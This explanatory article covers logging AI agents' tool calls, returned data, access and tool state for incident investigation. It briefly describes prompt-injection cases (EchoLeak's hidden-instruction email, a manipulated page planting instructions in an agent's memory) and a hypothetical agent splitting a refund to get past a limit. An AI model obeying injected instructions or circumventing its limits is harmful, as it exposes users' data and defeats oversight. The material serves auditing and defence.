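# Recording how AI agents use tools: calls, returned data, access and tool state

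## What a tool interaction is and what developers are asked to keep

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps by using tools. A tool is any outside program or service the agent can operate, such as a web browser, a database, a payment service or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and make purchases. The organisation that builds an agent is its developer, and the one that puts it into use is its deployer. Often one company is both.

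Everything a text-only chatbot produces is in the conversation, but an agent also changes things elsewhere, and the conversation can misdescribe those changes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that finishes by saying "Your flight has been booked", when what matters is whether the database contains a reservation. A developer who keeps only the conversation cannot check this. A fuller record covers what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and what state the tool was in before, during and after the interaction.

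Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) observes that people in the field use these terms loosely. The model is the trained network that takes in and generates text. The harness, also called the "scaffold" or "scaffolding", is the ordinary code around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and passes results back. The agent is the model and harness working together.

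### One tool call from end to end

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent when order 48213 will arrive. The shop has given the agent a tool named get_delivery_date. Before the model produces anything, the harness assembles its input: the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, and a definition of each tool, with its name, purpose and accepted arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives each tool's definition and later the result, but never the program behind the tool.

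The model then generates a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, but does not run the tool itself. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three fields in such a request: a unique identifier, the tool's name and the input. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) notes in its glossary that the request's fixed structure lets a developer log it, replay it and trace it to a particular version of the tool's code.

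Next the harness dispatches the call by reading the request, running the matching code and sending a query to the shop's order service. This query can differ from the request the model wrote. The harness may attach a credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a tool) that the model never receives. It may also fill in arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers not to make the model supply values that their code already has, and uses an order number as its example. In a shop that follows this advice, the model calls the tool with no arguments and the code inserts the order number, 48213, so a log of the model's request alone would show that the agent looked up an order but not which one.

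One request can also become several queries. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the support agents of the financial company Nubank, one of which handles card deliveries. When a task needs both the carrier's tracking status and the company's own order system, a single tool performs both lookups.

The order service receives the query on its own machines, which may belong to another company. The service may keep a tool-side log of what arrived, when, and under which credential. If the connection fails at this point, the harness can record only that it sent a query. Because a model may repeat a call after a failure or an unclear result, Gupta and colleagues require every tool that takes an action to be safe to call again. Repeating a lookup has almost no effect on the shop, but repeating an order for a replacement bank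 card could produce two cards.

The service then sends back its returned data, which includes any error message and might hold a warehouse code, an address and several dates. The harness can show the model only part of this. Nubank's tools, for example, pass on only the fields the model needs, because raw replies often contain dozens of internal fields that take up space and can distract the model. In the shop's case, the model might see a single date and use it to answer the customer. If that date is wrong, the error could come from the service's data or from the harness's trimming, and a developer who kept only the trimmed text cannot tell which.

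A program could record a tool interaction at five moments: the model's request, the harness's dispatch, the service's receipt, the reply, and the display of the final text to the model. The recording point is the component that writes the record. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format in which each finished call has two entries, one written before the tool runs, with the arguments, and one written after, with the result. A shared identifier joins them. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, write that a modern harness records a run in full, but this record covers only the agent's side, and neither entry shows what the service received.

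Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, so the developer's harness does not dispatch these calls. One request from a developer can trigger several searches before an answer comes back. The answer contains blocks that show what ran and what each call returned, so the developer's record of these calls contains only what Anthropic chose to send.

A real run repeats the cycle many times. An agent's activity log records its inputs and outputs, and the log of one run is called a transcript. The UK AI Security Institute's transcripts include the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests of nine models, and most transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages.

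In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and considered separately whether a log records inputs and results, permissions, and execution context. Under their criteria, identifiers, timestamps and success codes do not count as a record of inputs and results, nor does an agent's name count as a record of its permissions. They conclude that even detailed logs may not provide sufficient evidence. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which facts a later reader will need.

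### The seven items

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the needs of an investigator. An incident, in their definition, is an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. They sort the causes into system factors (training, the system prompt, faults in the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information at hand) and cognitive errors, such as overlooking a crucial input. To test which of these applied, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools. On tools, the authors ask developers to retain seven things about the agent's specific interaction:

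1. The actions that the agent used the tool to perform, or attempted to, including any API calls (requests from one program to another) and a description of what the agent was likely trying to achieve. In the shop, this is the call to get_delivery_date and its purpose of answering the customer.
2. The information that the tool provided, such as retrieved data or execution logs. The shop would keep the delivery date, and ideally the reply it came from.
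3. Any instructions for using the tool that the agent received, and by what route: the prompt, a few worked examples, training data or feedback during training. The shop put a description in the prompt.
4. How the agent gained access. The tool may have required nothing, the user or the developer may have supplied credentials, or the agent may have created its own account.
5. The information that the tool had available for personalization, which may be none, or the location and history of the user or of the agent. This hardly matters to a delivery lookup, but a product search on the same site might rank its results by past purchases.
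6. The tool's state before, during and after the interaction. The authors' example is the contents of a shopping cart. A lookup should leave the order record as it was, though the carrier may revise the date a minute later.
7. Any errors that arose and their causes, for example a paywall, a system that blocks bots, or an API error code.

One of the paper's examples shows why the last item matters. A support agent looks up customers' order histories through an API, but a rate limit (a cap on the number of requests) sometimes blocks the lookup, and the agent then gives generic advice. Someone who read only the advice might blame the model, but the error code indicates that the problem was with the tool. The third item matters for a similar reason. Gupta and colleagues report that ambiguous tool descriptions lead models to send wrong parameters, call tools at the wrong time or misread the output,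 and an investigator could not check for this without the description as it stood that day.

A program can copy an argument, a reply or an error code as it occurs, but a person or another model has to infer afterwards what the agent was "likely trying to achieve" or what caused an error. Those inferences may be wrong, so a careful developer would keep them apart from the raw data. Ezell and colleagues word several of the items as descriptions, and a summary would satisfy those items on their own. In addition to the descriptions, though, they ask developers to store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the other components by default, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for user and session.

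### What goes in an incident report and what stays on file

Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep the seven items but do not expect them in every incident report. Other people may read these reports, which should include only basic information about each tool: what it is and which version, what actions it allows, what data or services it reaches, how to use it, whether it requires a key or a login, and what it collects about users. Much of this is already public, and a report can link to archived copies of the pages from the time of the incident.

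For the shop, a report would state that the order service requires a key and describe what the service generally does with customers' histories. The retained record would show how this particular agent got its key and what history the service had for this customer.

The authors divide activity logs in the same way. A report can include redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing about the user, while the developer keeps the complete version and gives it to investigators on request. They divide the logs because the most useful material, such as prompts and the model's reasoning, is often personal or commercially sensitive. To show the limits of having only the public part, they use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email with hidden instructions could draw out private data. Public advisories describe what happened, but the authors think investigators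 would need the email as the agent took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning to establish why the agent complied.

The split works only if the file still exists when it is needed and an investigator is entitled to request it. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on voluntary adoption and that there is no dedicated, secure infrastructure for sharing such material. The arguments over how long to keep complete logs are about privacy and storage cost.

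### What the 2026 proposal adds for security incidents

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew up their own list in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, with input from 23 experts in academia and industry. They focus on agents that an attacker has compromised, and their list adds substantially to the 2025 framework. They describe that framework as one for non-security incidents, which slightly understates its scope, since its case study is EchoLeak and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads) recurs in its examples.

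Under the 2025 item on access, developers would record where the credential came from, but the item does not explicitly cover which identity the agent used for each call. An agent may have several identities. It may act with a particular user's permissions, or under an identity of its own with different permissions. Suppose the shop's customer asks about a stranger's order and gets an answer. If the agent queried the service under the customer's login, the service failed to enforce its own limits. If it used a shop account that can read every order, the fault lies in how the shop set up the agent's access.

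Delegation means acting with authority that a user or another agent has passed on. Pustozerova and colleagues want the full chain of delegation recorded, back to the person or agent that started the task, because a problem may have begun with that initiator, a malicious agent further down the chain, a tool, or a garbled message between agents.

They also ask for a record of what the agent reads from and writes to memory, the stored notes it can consult in later runs. An attacker can plant an instruction there that takes effect weeks later, and the transcript of the later run would not show who planted it. Finally, they ask for a record of effects on the operating system. A coding agent may run a program with consequences well beyond the tool it called, and the raw events are hard to interpret. For example, a log may record a click on a region of a web page when the investigator needs to know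 that the agent pressed "approve".

| Subject | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Actions used or attempted, with likely purpose | Exact tools and arguments |
| Returned data | Information the tool provided | Responses, and provenance of external data |
| Usage instructions | Content and route | No separate entry; part of the agent's full context |
| Access | How the agent gained it | Agent identity, authentication tokens, delegation chain |
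| Personalization | Information available to the tool | No entry |
| Tool state | Before, during and after | No entry for tool state as such |
| Memory | No separate entry | Reads and writes |
| Operating system | No separate entry | Any actions taken on it |
| Errors | Errors and their causes | No separate entry |

Each list includes items the other lacks, and a developer who adopted only the later one could fail to record the shopping cart. Both lists are still proposals. Pustozerova and colleagues call theirs preliminary and leave open which elements should be mandatory. They also point out that the logging articles of the EU's AI Act prescribe no specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

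The 2026 paper also separates the evidence a developer logs from the information a report discloses, and it adds a reason missing from the earlier paper. An attacker could target a system whose operator must report incidents, so that the resulting report exposes trade secrets. This strengthens the case for keeping logged evidence and disclosed information separate. It also means the retained file needs protection, especially if it includes authentication tokens.

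### What activity logs leave out

Ezell and colleagues say that activity logs would show much of the information they ask for. For example, the agent's outputs may show the API requests it attempted, and the conversation may show a key or login that a user gave the agent. They also say that some of the information may appear in neither the logs nor public documents.

Their example is an agent that operates a browser. Its activity log consists of snapshots of what the browser held at successive moments. If the user or the agent agreed to a website's data-collection policy in an earlier session, the snapshots may not show this, even though the consent affects what the site collects now. A developer that provides the tool itself, as OpenAI did when it gave its Operator agent a browser of its own, can obtain such information. The authors argue that the developer should be prepared to report it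 on request.

When the agent works in the user's own browser or computer, the user may have the missing information about which accounts and permissions the agent received, which cookies the browser accepts, and which code libraries are installed. The authors suggest that developers ask users to volunteer these details, either in advance or when an incident occurs, much as ordinary software asks for diagnostic data.

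## Attempted, completed and failed actions

A tool call in an activity log shows only that the model issued a request. The call may have had no effect, because a request can stop or be misdirected at several points on its way to the service. Six terms describe how far a call got.

| Term | Meaning | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model generated a request with a tool name and arguments | The model's output |
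| Blocked | A rule, a filter or a person stopped the request before the harness sent it | The verdict, and who or what gave it |
| Sent | The harness passed the request on towards the service | The harness's entry for the outgoing request |
| Received | The request reached the service | The tool-side log, or any reply from the service |
| Carried out | The service did what the request specified | The service's record of the change, or a reply that confirms it |
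| Unknown outcome | The harness sent the request, and no record at hand settles whether the service acted | A "sent" entry without a conclusive reply |

The table leaves out "failed" because the word covers several different outcomes. A service may refuse a request, break down partway through it, or complete it but lose the reply. In the last case, the harness records an error even though the action succeeded.

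*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident log with separate fields for several of these stages. One field holds the tool name and arguments that the model proposed. Another holds the verdict of each automatic check (allow, deny or escalate) and the version of the policy in force. If a person had to approve the call, the record includes who approved it, when, and the prompt they saw. A separate field holds the observed outcome. With these fields, a developer could tell whether a bad call went through because a rule failed to stop it or because a person approved it after reading a misleading prompt.

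*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format in which every record must classify the action and track its outcome. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards. A required outcome field is useful only if it allows "unknown" as a value. Otherwise, a program that lost its connection must record a success or failure that it cannot confirm. Kainan and Hershman's two-entry format handles this case fairly well, because an entry before the call with no matching entry after it shows that the outcome is unknown.

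### A refund that timed out

Suppose the lamp in order 48213 arrives broken, and the customer asks the shop's agent to refund the $120. The agent calls the issue_refund tool. The harness waits ten seconds for the payment service, then reports a timeout to the model. The model generates the same request again, which also times out. The harness's entries in these invented log lines are consistent with three different outcomes.

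```
HARNESS LOG (the same in every case)
14:02:07  call_A  issue_refund  order=48213  amount=120.00  sent
14:02:17  call_A  error=timeout
14:02:20  call_B  issue_refund  order=48213  amount=120.00  sent
14:02:30  call_B  error=timeout

PAYMENT SERVICE LOG: one refund
14:02:08  req_71  refund  order=48213  amount=120.00  received
14:02:09  req_71  completed  refund=R-310

PAYMENT SERVICE LOG: two refunds
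14:02:08  req_71  refund  order=48213  amount=120.00  received
14:02:09  req_71  completed  refund=R-310
14:02:21  req_72  refund  order=48213  amount=120.00  received
14:02:22  req_72  completed  refund=R-311

PAYMENT SERVICE LOG: no refund
14:02:08  req_71  refund  order=48213  amount=120.00  received
14:02:21  req_72  refund  order=48213  amount=120.00  received
14:02:40  req_71  cancelled  reason=bank_unavailable
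14:02:40  req_72  cancelled  reason=bank_unavailable
```

In the case with one refund, the service paid the refund for call_A but its reply was lost, and call_B never reached the service. In the case with two refunds, both requests reached the service and both replies were lost. In the case with no refund, the service accepted both requests but could not reach the bank, and it cancelled them after the harness had stopped waiting.

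Only the payment service's log distinguishes attempted, completed and failed actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) says that both the deployer and the tool provider could log tool use, and that the deployer's log would likely be better for studying the agent's behaviour and the provider's for studying the tool's impacts. The shop needs the provider's log, and has to request it if another company owns the payment service.

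The service's log lines do not include call_A or call_B, so an investigator has to match them by order, amount and time. That is unreliable if an employee refunded the same order by hand in the same minute, or if the clocks are out of sync. In an example from a post on the blog tianpan.co (2026), two clocks 800 milliseconds apart can make a tool appear to return before the harness called it. Matching is simple if the harness sends its call identifier with the request and the service logs it. The line for req_71 would then include call_A, linking refund R-310 to that attempt.

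An idempotency key can prevent a double payment, which the identifier cannot do because call_A and call_B are separate calls. The key is a label that the harness attaches to the request. The service stores the outcome under that label and, if another request arrives with the same label, returns the stored outcome instead of paying again.

```
PAYMENT SERVICE LOG: both calls carry the same key
14:02:08  req_71  key=return-9034  call=call_A  received
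14:02:09  req_71  completed  refund=R-310
14:02:21  req_72  key=return-9034  call=call_B  repeat_of=req_71  refund=R-310
```

The harness can now safely try a third time, and the reply will contain the number R-310. An investigator can tell from these lines that the service paid only once, although the agent requested the payment twice.

The key works only if it stays the same across attempts. A harness that makes a new key for every tool call would give call_A and call_B different keys, and the service would pay both refunds. A key built from the order number and the amount would be the same for separate refunds of equal value, so a customer who returns two $120 lamps from one order would get only one refund. The number of the return request, 9034 in this example, avoids both problems. Services also tend to discard old keys, so a retry a month later may count as new. The log should therefore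 contain the key as well as the call identifier.

If a service does not accept keys, the harness can look up existing refunds on the order before it tries again, and the log should include that lookup. A lookup is less safe than a key. In the third case, a lookup at 14:02:32 would have found two requests that the service had neither paid nor refused.

### What blocked and failed attempts reveal

Suppose a shop limits its agent to $200 per refund. A customer demands $600. The agent proposes a $600 refund, the harness blocks it, and the agent then sends three refunds of $200 each. A log of only completed actions would show three refunds within the limit. If the log also includes the blocked request, the developer has a reason to check whether the agent split the sum to get past the rule, although the customer may have returned three items.

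Blocked calls are also the main evidence of how well the blocking rule works. If most of the refunds blocked by a limit turn out to be legitimate, the limit is too strict. If the agent never proposes a refund above the limit, the developer learns little about whether the block works.

Some harnesses discard failures by design. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes a web agent of the same name whose working history includes only successful actions. If an attempt fails and the harness retries it, the history contains only the action that succeeded. The harness writes each line after execution because some values, such as the final text in a form field, are not known earlier. A history like this keeps the model's input short, but it is a poor basis for an investigation. If such a harness crashed in the middle of a payment, the history would contain no line for that payment.

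When a developer does keep failures, each kind of error calls for somewhat different details:

- For an API error, a developer should keep the code, the full message, and the name of the component that produced it. A timeout usually comes from the harness, which stopped waiting, and is no evidence about what the service did.
- For a rate limit, the useful details are which limit applied, when the service would accept requests again, and what the agent did in the meantime. Waiting is harmless, while switching to another account to get around the limit may not be.
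- For a paywall, the log needs the page as the site delivered it and whether the agent had a subscriber's login. Without the login detail, a reader cannot tell an article that the agent had no right to read from one that it failed to open.
- For bot detection, the log should include the challenge page and the agent's next step. An agent that gives up has behaved differently from one that tries to solve the puzzle.

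A site may return a paywall or bot check with the same status code as a normal page, and a program that later looks only for error codes will then count it as a success. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) classes error codes as metadata, along with timestamps and token counts, and puts tool outputs in a different category. A developer who keeps the metadata but drops the outputs would lose the page that explains the failure.

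### What the OpenTelemetry conventions require

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about running software. In its terms, a trace is the linked record of one run, and a span is the part that covers one operation. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the fields in these records, so that one company's monitoring product can read what another company's agent software wrote. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for executing a tool, with eight fields. For call_A, they would look like this:

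| Field | Requirement | Value for call_A |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | Required | execute_tool |
| error.type | Required if the operation ended in an error | timeout |
| gen_ai.tool.name | Recommended | issue_refund |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | Recommended if available | call_A |
| gen_ai.tool.type | Recommended if available | function |
| gen_ai.tool.description | Recommended if available | Refunds a customer's order |
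| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | Opt-in | order 48213, amount 120.00 |
| gen_ai.tool.call.result | Opt-in | none |

The operation name is the only field that every tool span must have, and its value is the same for every tool. The tool's name is a recommended field, though it should also appear in the span's title. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from a database company, reports that version 1.41 made the name in the title a requirement. The error type holds a class of error, such as "timeout" or "500", but not the details of a particular refusal. The tool type distinguishes functions, which the client's code runs; extensions, which call outside services from the agent's side; and datastores, which the agent searches for information.

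Recording arguments and results is opt-in, so under the default settings the shop's trace would show that the agent ran issue_refund twice and that both calls timed out, but not the $120 or the order number. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines an action as covered if it appears in the log at all, and recoverable if enough fields survive to reconstruct it. The paper measures action coverage rate and record fidelity separately because a log with few details about each action can score well on coverage and badly on fidelity. In the shop's default trace, the refund is covered but not recoverable.

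OpenTelemetry defines the result field as the result of a successful execution. If a payment service refused a refund and explained why, the explanation would not belong in that field, even if the developer had turned on content capture. A bot-check page returned with a normal status code could be recorded there as a success.

None of the eight fields records a block, an approval, an attempt number or an idempotency key, though developers can add their own fields. A blocked refund might produce no tool span, because no tool ran. By default, its only trace could be in the span for the model's output, where a recommended field gives the reason the model stopped ("tool_calls" in Greptime's examples). A reader could see that the model asked for a tool and that no tool span followed, but the tool's name would be in the output messages, which are opt-in.

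OpenTelemetry leaves content out because prompts, arguments and results are often large and sensitive, and because the people who monitor a system's performance may have no right to read its users' data. Developers can record no content, record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, since developers can then restrict access to just the content. Its text still listed a common format for those references as a to-do. According to Greptime's guide, most production teams end up with separate storage, though it gives no figures. The guide also notes that many products turn on content capture through a single setting, so the shop could have recorded the $120 by changing one line before the incident.

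Greptime describes further conventions that could help show whether a sent request was received. They cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's side and the tool's side each write a span, and if both pass on the trace's identifier, the tool's span appears beneath the agent's. In the shop example, a span from the payment service beneath call_A would show that the request arrived. A missing span would be weaker evidence that it did not arrive, because the service may not produce spans.

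OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. The old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move. In the new repository, the conventions had the status "Development", with no official release by August 21. Field names may therefore change, and older software may keep using earlier ones by default. Wang advises developers to treat the set of fields they emit as a versioned interface. Storing the version with the records would help later investigators.

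Products also apply the conventions unevenly. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranks the main products. He places OpenLIT near the top, although it writes tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of giving each call a child span. A child span has its own start, end and error, so a reader can see that call_A timed out before call_B began. Without child spans, the two refunds may appear as two mentions of issue_refund within one longer operation. Other products rename the standard fields, and Groves warns that mismatched names can produce zeros on a dashboard with no error message. He recommends looking at the raw spans, which the shop could do by running a test refund and checking the log.

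### Why "clicked at x, y" is not yet an action

The refund tool has a name and typed arguments, so its calls are fairly easy to read. An agent that works through a screen leaves a much less informative record. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reproduces the tool description for one such agent, Evocua-32B, which has a single tool for the whole computer. The model picks an action, such as left_click, key or scroll, and adds x and y coordinates for mouse actions. If this agent issued the refund on the payment service's website, the complete and accurate log of its last call could read "left_click, 812, 446". That entry doesn't show whether the agent clicked "Refund", "Cancel" or an advertisement.

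Other agents refer to an element of the page. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), the harness can attach an identifier to each element, and the model then produces an action such as "click [1582]". This is more precise than coordinates, but a reader needs the list of elements from that moment to know which one the number refers to.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses a benchmark called WebStep to connect low-level events, such as clicks and typing, to their meaning. Each test website comes with a parallel model of what the site contains and what each operation does. As the agent works, the benchmark tracks the corresponding changes in the model and merges the events into entries such as "create issue" or "star repository", along with the item concerned. Researchers can then see which items the agent visited and which operations it used. The method depends on having built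 the websites, so a developer whose agent visits someone else's site has no such model and must determine what the events mean in another way.

One option is to record more at the moment of the click. LiteAgent, the test system in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), inserts a script into the browser that logs the type of each action, any text the agent entered, the page address, the time since the previous action and the identifier of the element, which shows which button was clicked. It also records a video of the screen. The recorder for human demonstrations in *Back to Basics* (2026) goes further by linking each action to the requests the page sent as a result and to the replies, while the server keeps an independent log. Records like these would give the shop the click, the button labelled "Refund", the outgoing request for $120 and the service's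 answer. They would also show whether a second click sent a second request.

A recorder's position limits what it can capture. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) found that the operating system's interfaces exposed the browser's tabs and address bar but missed changes inside the page, so it added a browser extension to record them.

Developers can also infer the meaning of recorded actions afterwards. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026), a model reads a session backwards and groups clicks and keystrokes into meaningful operations, on the principle that later outcomes help explain earlier actions. This can work on logs that weren't designed for it, but the resulting labels are guesses, and replacing the clicks and keystrokes with them would be a mistake. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) keeps the low-level events and places functions,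 consequences, methods and goals above them. If one person reaches a button by mouse and another reaches it by keyboard, their actions look alike at the higher levels but still differ at the lowest.

Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* that reliance on clicks and keystrokes makes agents brittle, expensive to run and hard to audit. They propose "web verbs", functions with structured inputs, structured outputs and documented behaviour. A refund verb, for example, would put the order and the amount in the log by default. Web verbs help only on sites for which somebody has written them, so developers will need to record clicks well for some time. A typed request can also time out, and its log would then leave the same doubt about the outcome as call_A.

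### Recording what the agent was trying to do

The description of likely purpose that Ezell and colleagues ask for would be useful here, because the same two refund calls could come from an agent retrying after a timeout or from one that a customer had persuaded to issue the refund twice. But "intent" has several meanings in this literature, and a program can observe some more directly than others.

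In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) focus on the user's intent, which they want auditors to be able to link to delegation, authorization and execution. The customer's message about the broken lamp is direct evidence of that intent. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses "intent" to mean the proposed call, with its tool name and arguments. A program can copy this call exactly, but the call does not contain a purpose. The design leaves out the model's reasoning on the grounds that reasoning varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a provider's contract that forbids developers to log it.

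Some agents also state a reason for their actions. The WebChallenger agent writes a "Reason for Action" in the same model output in which it selects the action. A log can accurately record that the model produced this text, but the text may not describe what drove the choice. It is still worth keeping because it was written before the outcome. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm system for computer-use agents. One of its signals, for what the paper calls the say-do gap, fires when an agent announces a change of strategy but repeats one of its previous three actions. A developer who recorded the announcement as the agent's purpose would be describing a new approach that the agent never took.

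A description written later is an interpretation, and it can be biased because its writer usually knows how the run ended. A reviewer might call the second refund attempt a sensible retry if the customer received one refund, but careless if the customer received two, although the agent had the same information in both cases. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audits automatic detectors of agent behaviour on arithmetic and chemistry tasks, and finds that their labels can also describe the trace incompletely or misleadingly, even when they follow the rules correctly. The paper's remedy is to make the evidence behind each label open to inspection.

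The description that Ezell and colleagues want should therefore be kept as a note attached to the log. The log itself should contain the customer's message, the model's stated reason and the proposed call word for word, each with its source. The note should list its writer (or the model and version that produced it), the date, the entries it relies on, and whether the writer already knew the outcome. For the refund, it might read: "The agent probably took the timeout to mean that no refund had gone through. This note is based on call_A, its error and call_B, and was written after the payment service's log arrived." A later investigator who disagrees can add another note and leave the first one in place.

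## What the tool returned and what the agent saw

A tool's reply goes to the harness first, and the harness may shorten it before the model receives any of it. Over a long run, the harness may then shorten it again. One tool call can therefore leave behind three different texts:

- The raw reply is everything the tool sent back.
- The delivered text is the part or version of the reply that the harness put into the model's input.
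- The remaining text is whatever is still in the input at a later step, when the agent acts on it.

Logs often merge the three. OpenTelemetry's conventions, for example, have a single opt-in field for a tool's result.

### A warning at character 30,000

A customer asks the shop's agent whether the lamp from order 48213 is safe to hang in a bathroom. The agent requests the lamp's manual, and the manufacturer's server returns 50,000 characters. To save space, the harness delivers only the first 10,000, which describe the lamp and its fittings. A sentence at character 30,000 warns against use in damp rooms. The agent answers that a bathroom is fine. A full log of this invented case would look like this:

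```
15:10:02  call_F  get_product_manual  product=lamp-77
15:10:03  call_F  raw_reply       50,000 characters
15:10:03  call_F  delivered_text  characters 1-10,000  cut_notice=none
15:10:06  answer  "Yes, you can hang this lamp in a bathroom."
```

If the shop kept only the raw reply, an investigator would find the warning in it and wrongly conclude that the model had overlooked it. Ezell and colleagues call this an observation failure, in which an agent does not detect an input or pay enough attention to it. The harness caused the error, and the warning was never in the model's input, so a shop that replaced the model would have the same problem with the next customer. If the shop kept only the delivered text, the manual would appear to contain no warning, and the manufacturer would seem to be at fault.

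The shop needs to keep the raw reply and either the text that the harness delivered or the exact range it covered. It should also keep any notice that the text was cut. If the delivered text had ended with a note that 40,000 characters were missing and that the agent could request them, the model would have had a reason to continue and would be partly to blame for stopping.

If the harness summarizes a tool's reply instead of cutting it, a character range cannot show what the agent saw. Often another model writes the summary, so the log should include that model's version, instructions and output. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether the summarizing model dropped a warning or the answering model ignored it.

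### What is still in the input forty steps later

Suppose instead that the harness delivered the whole manual at step 3. By step 25 the conversation had grown too long, so the harness replaced the manual with the summary "ceiling lamp, 60 watts, fittings included". The customer asked about the bathroom at step 40. The transcript contains the warning, and the model had received it earlier, but it was no longer in the input when the agent answered. An investigator who reads the messages in order could easily miss this.

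Replacing older material with a summary is called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gathers measurements of what is lost in the process. On the ConPACT test suite, compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set and usually performed worse than no compaction. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them in the input preserved most of them.

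A harness can also replace an old tool output with a placeholder and leave the rest of the input unchanged. On a set of coding problems, agents using this method solved as many problems as agents using summaries, at lower cost. Shah and Kathrotia think the two results suggest that constraints are lost because text is rewritten, not because it is shortened. That is plausible, but one test measured constraints and the other measured solved problems, so neither directly compares how well the two methods preserve constraints. A placeholder would also have removed the lamp warning from the input, and the agent would have had to reload the manual to see it again.

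The simplest complete record is a copy of the model's entire input at every step. It is also repetitive, since each input usually contains most of the previous one. A developer can avoid the repetition by storing each piece of text once and logging which pieces made up each input:

```
step 3   input: system_v12, msg_1, manual_full
step 25  compaction: manual_full -> summary_4
step 40  input: system_v12, msg_1, summary_4, msg_19
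```

From these lines, an investigator can rebuild the input at step 40 and see that the manual was not in it.

### Three ways the harness can fail

Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, treat compaction as one case of a wider problem. In their account, a harness moves material between four stores: the model's current input, the history of the run, a memory that lasts across runs, and the outside environment. They count eight kinds of transfer, including compaction, receiving a tool's output, loading instructions, writing to memory, taking actions, and undoing earlier steps. Conventional traces log prompts and tool calls but omit much of what changes during a transfer. The paper sorts the failures into three modes.

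Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read a single manipulated product page, saved its hidden instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites. They want the harness to label each piece of text with its source and trust level when it arrives. The harness has to apply the label because the text itself can contain a false one. In a study that replayed existing agent runs, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

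Compaction can drop a user's constraint. Similarly, a harness that merges old memories can keep a claim but drop the limits on its use. For example, a customer's remark that "returns are always free for me" might become a stored fact that this customer gets free returns. Researchers found this effect, which they named authority collapse, in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

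When an agent abandons a step, the harness may remove it from the transcript while traces survive elsewhere, such as in the KV cache, where a model's server stores calculations for text it has already processed. In tests on seven families of open-weight models, leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the discarded text was absent from the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. So even an exact copy of the model's input can omit something that affected the output. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps its state across an abandoned step. Commercial services often hide that state, and the harness can then record only that it could not check for leftover traces.

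### Which fields are missing, and how much they help

Existing trace formats, OpenTelemetry's among them, supply timestamps, component roles and call identifiers. Shah and Kathrotia find that they lack:

- labels for the source's trustworthiness and the data's sensitivity
- a comparison of the user's constraints before and after compaction
- links from a merged memory back to the texts it came from
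- a count of how many times the agent has used each approval
- a link between a restored snapshot and the state of the server's cache.

Their proposed record combines these fields with identifiers and hashes for the text that entered and left each transfer. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a text. Even a small change to the text produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. For the lamp manual, the hash of the raw reply would differ from the hash of the delivered text, so an investigator would know without reading either text that the harness had altered the reply.

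Shah and Kathrotia wrote a prototype of the design and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were benign, and the rest each contained one of six kinds of planted fault, with 20 runs per kind. They compared their records with OpenTelemetry-style spans and with a log of tool calls only.

| Record | Faults detected | Benign runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
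| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
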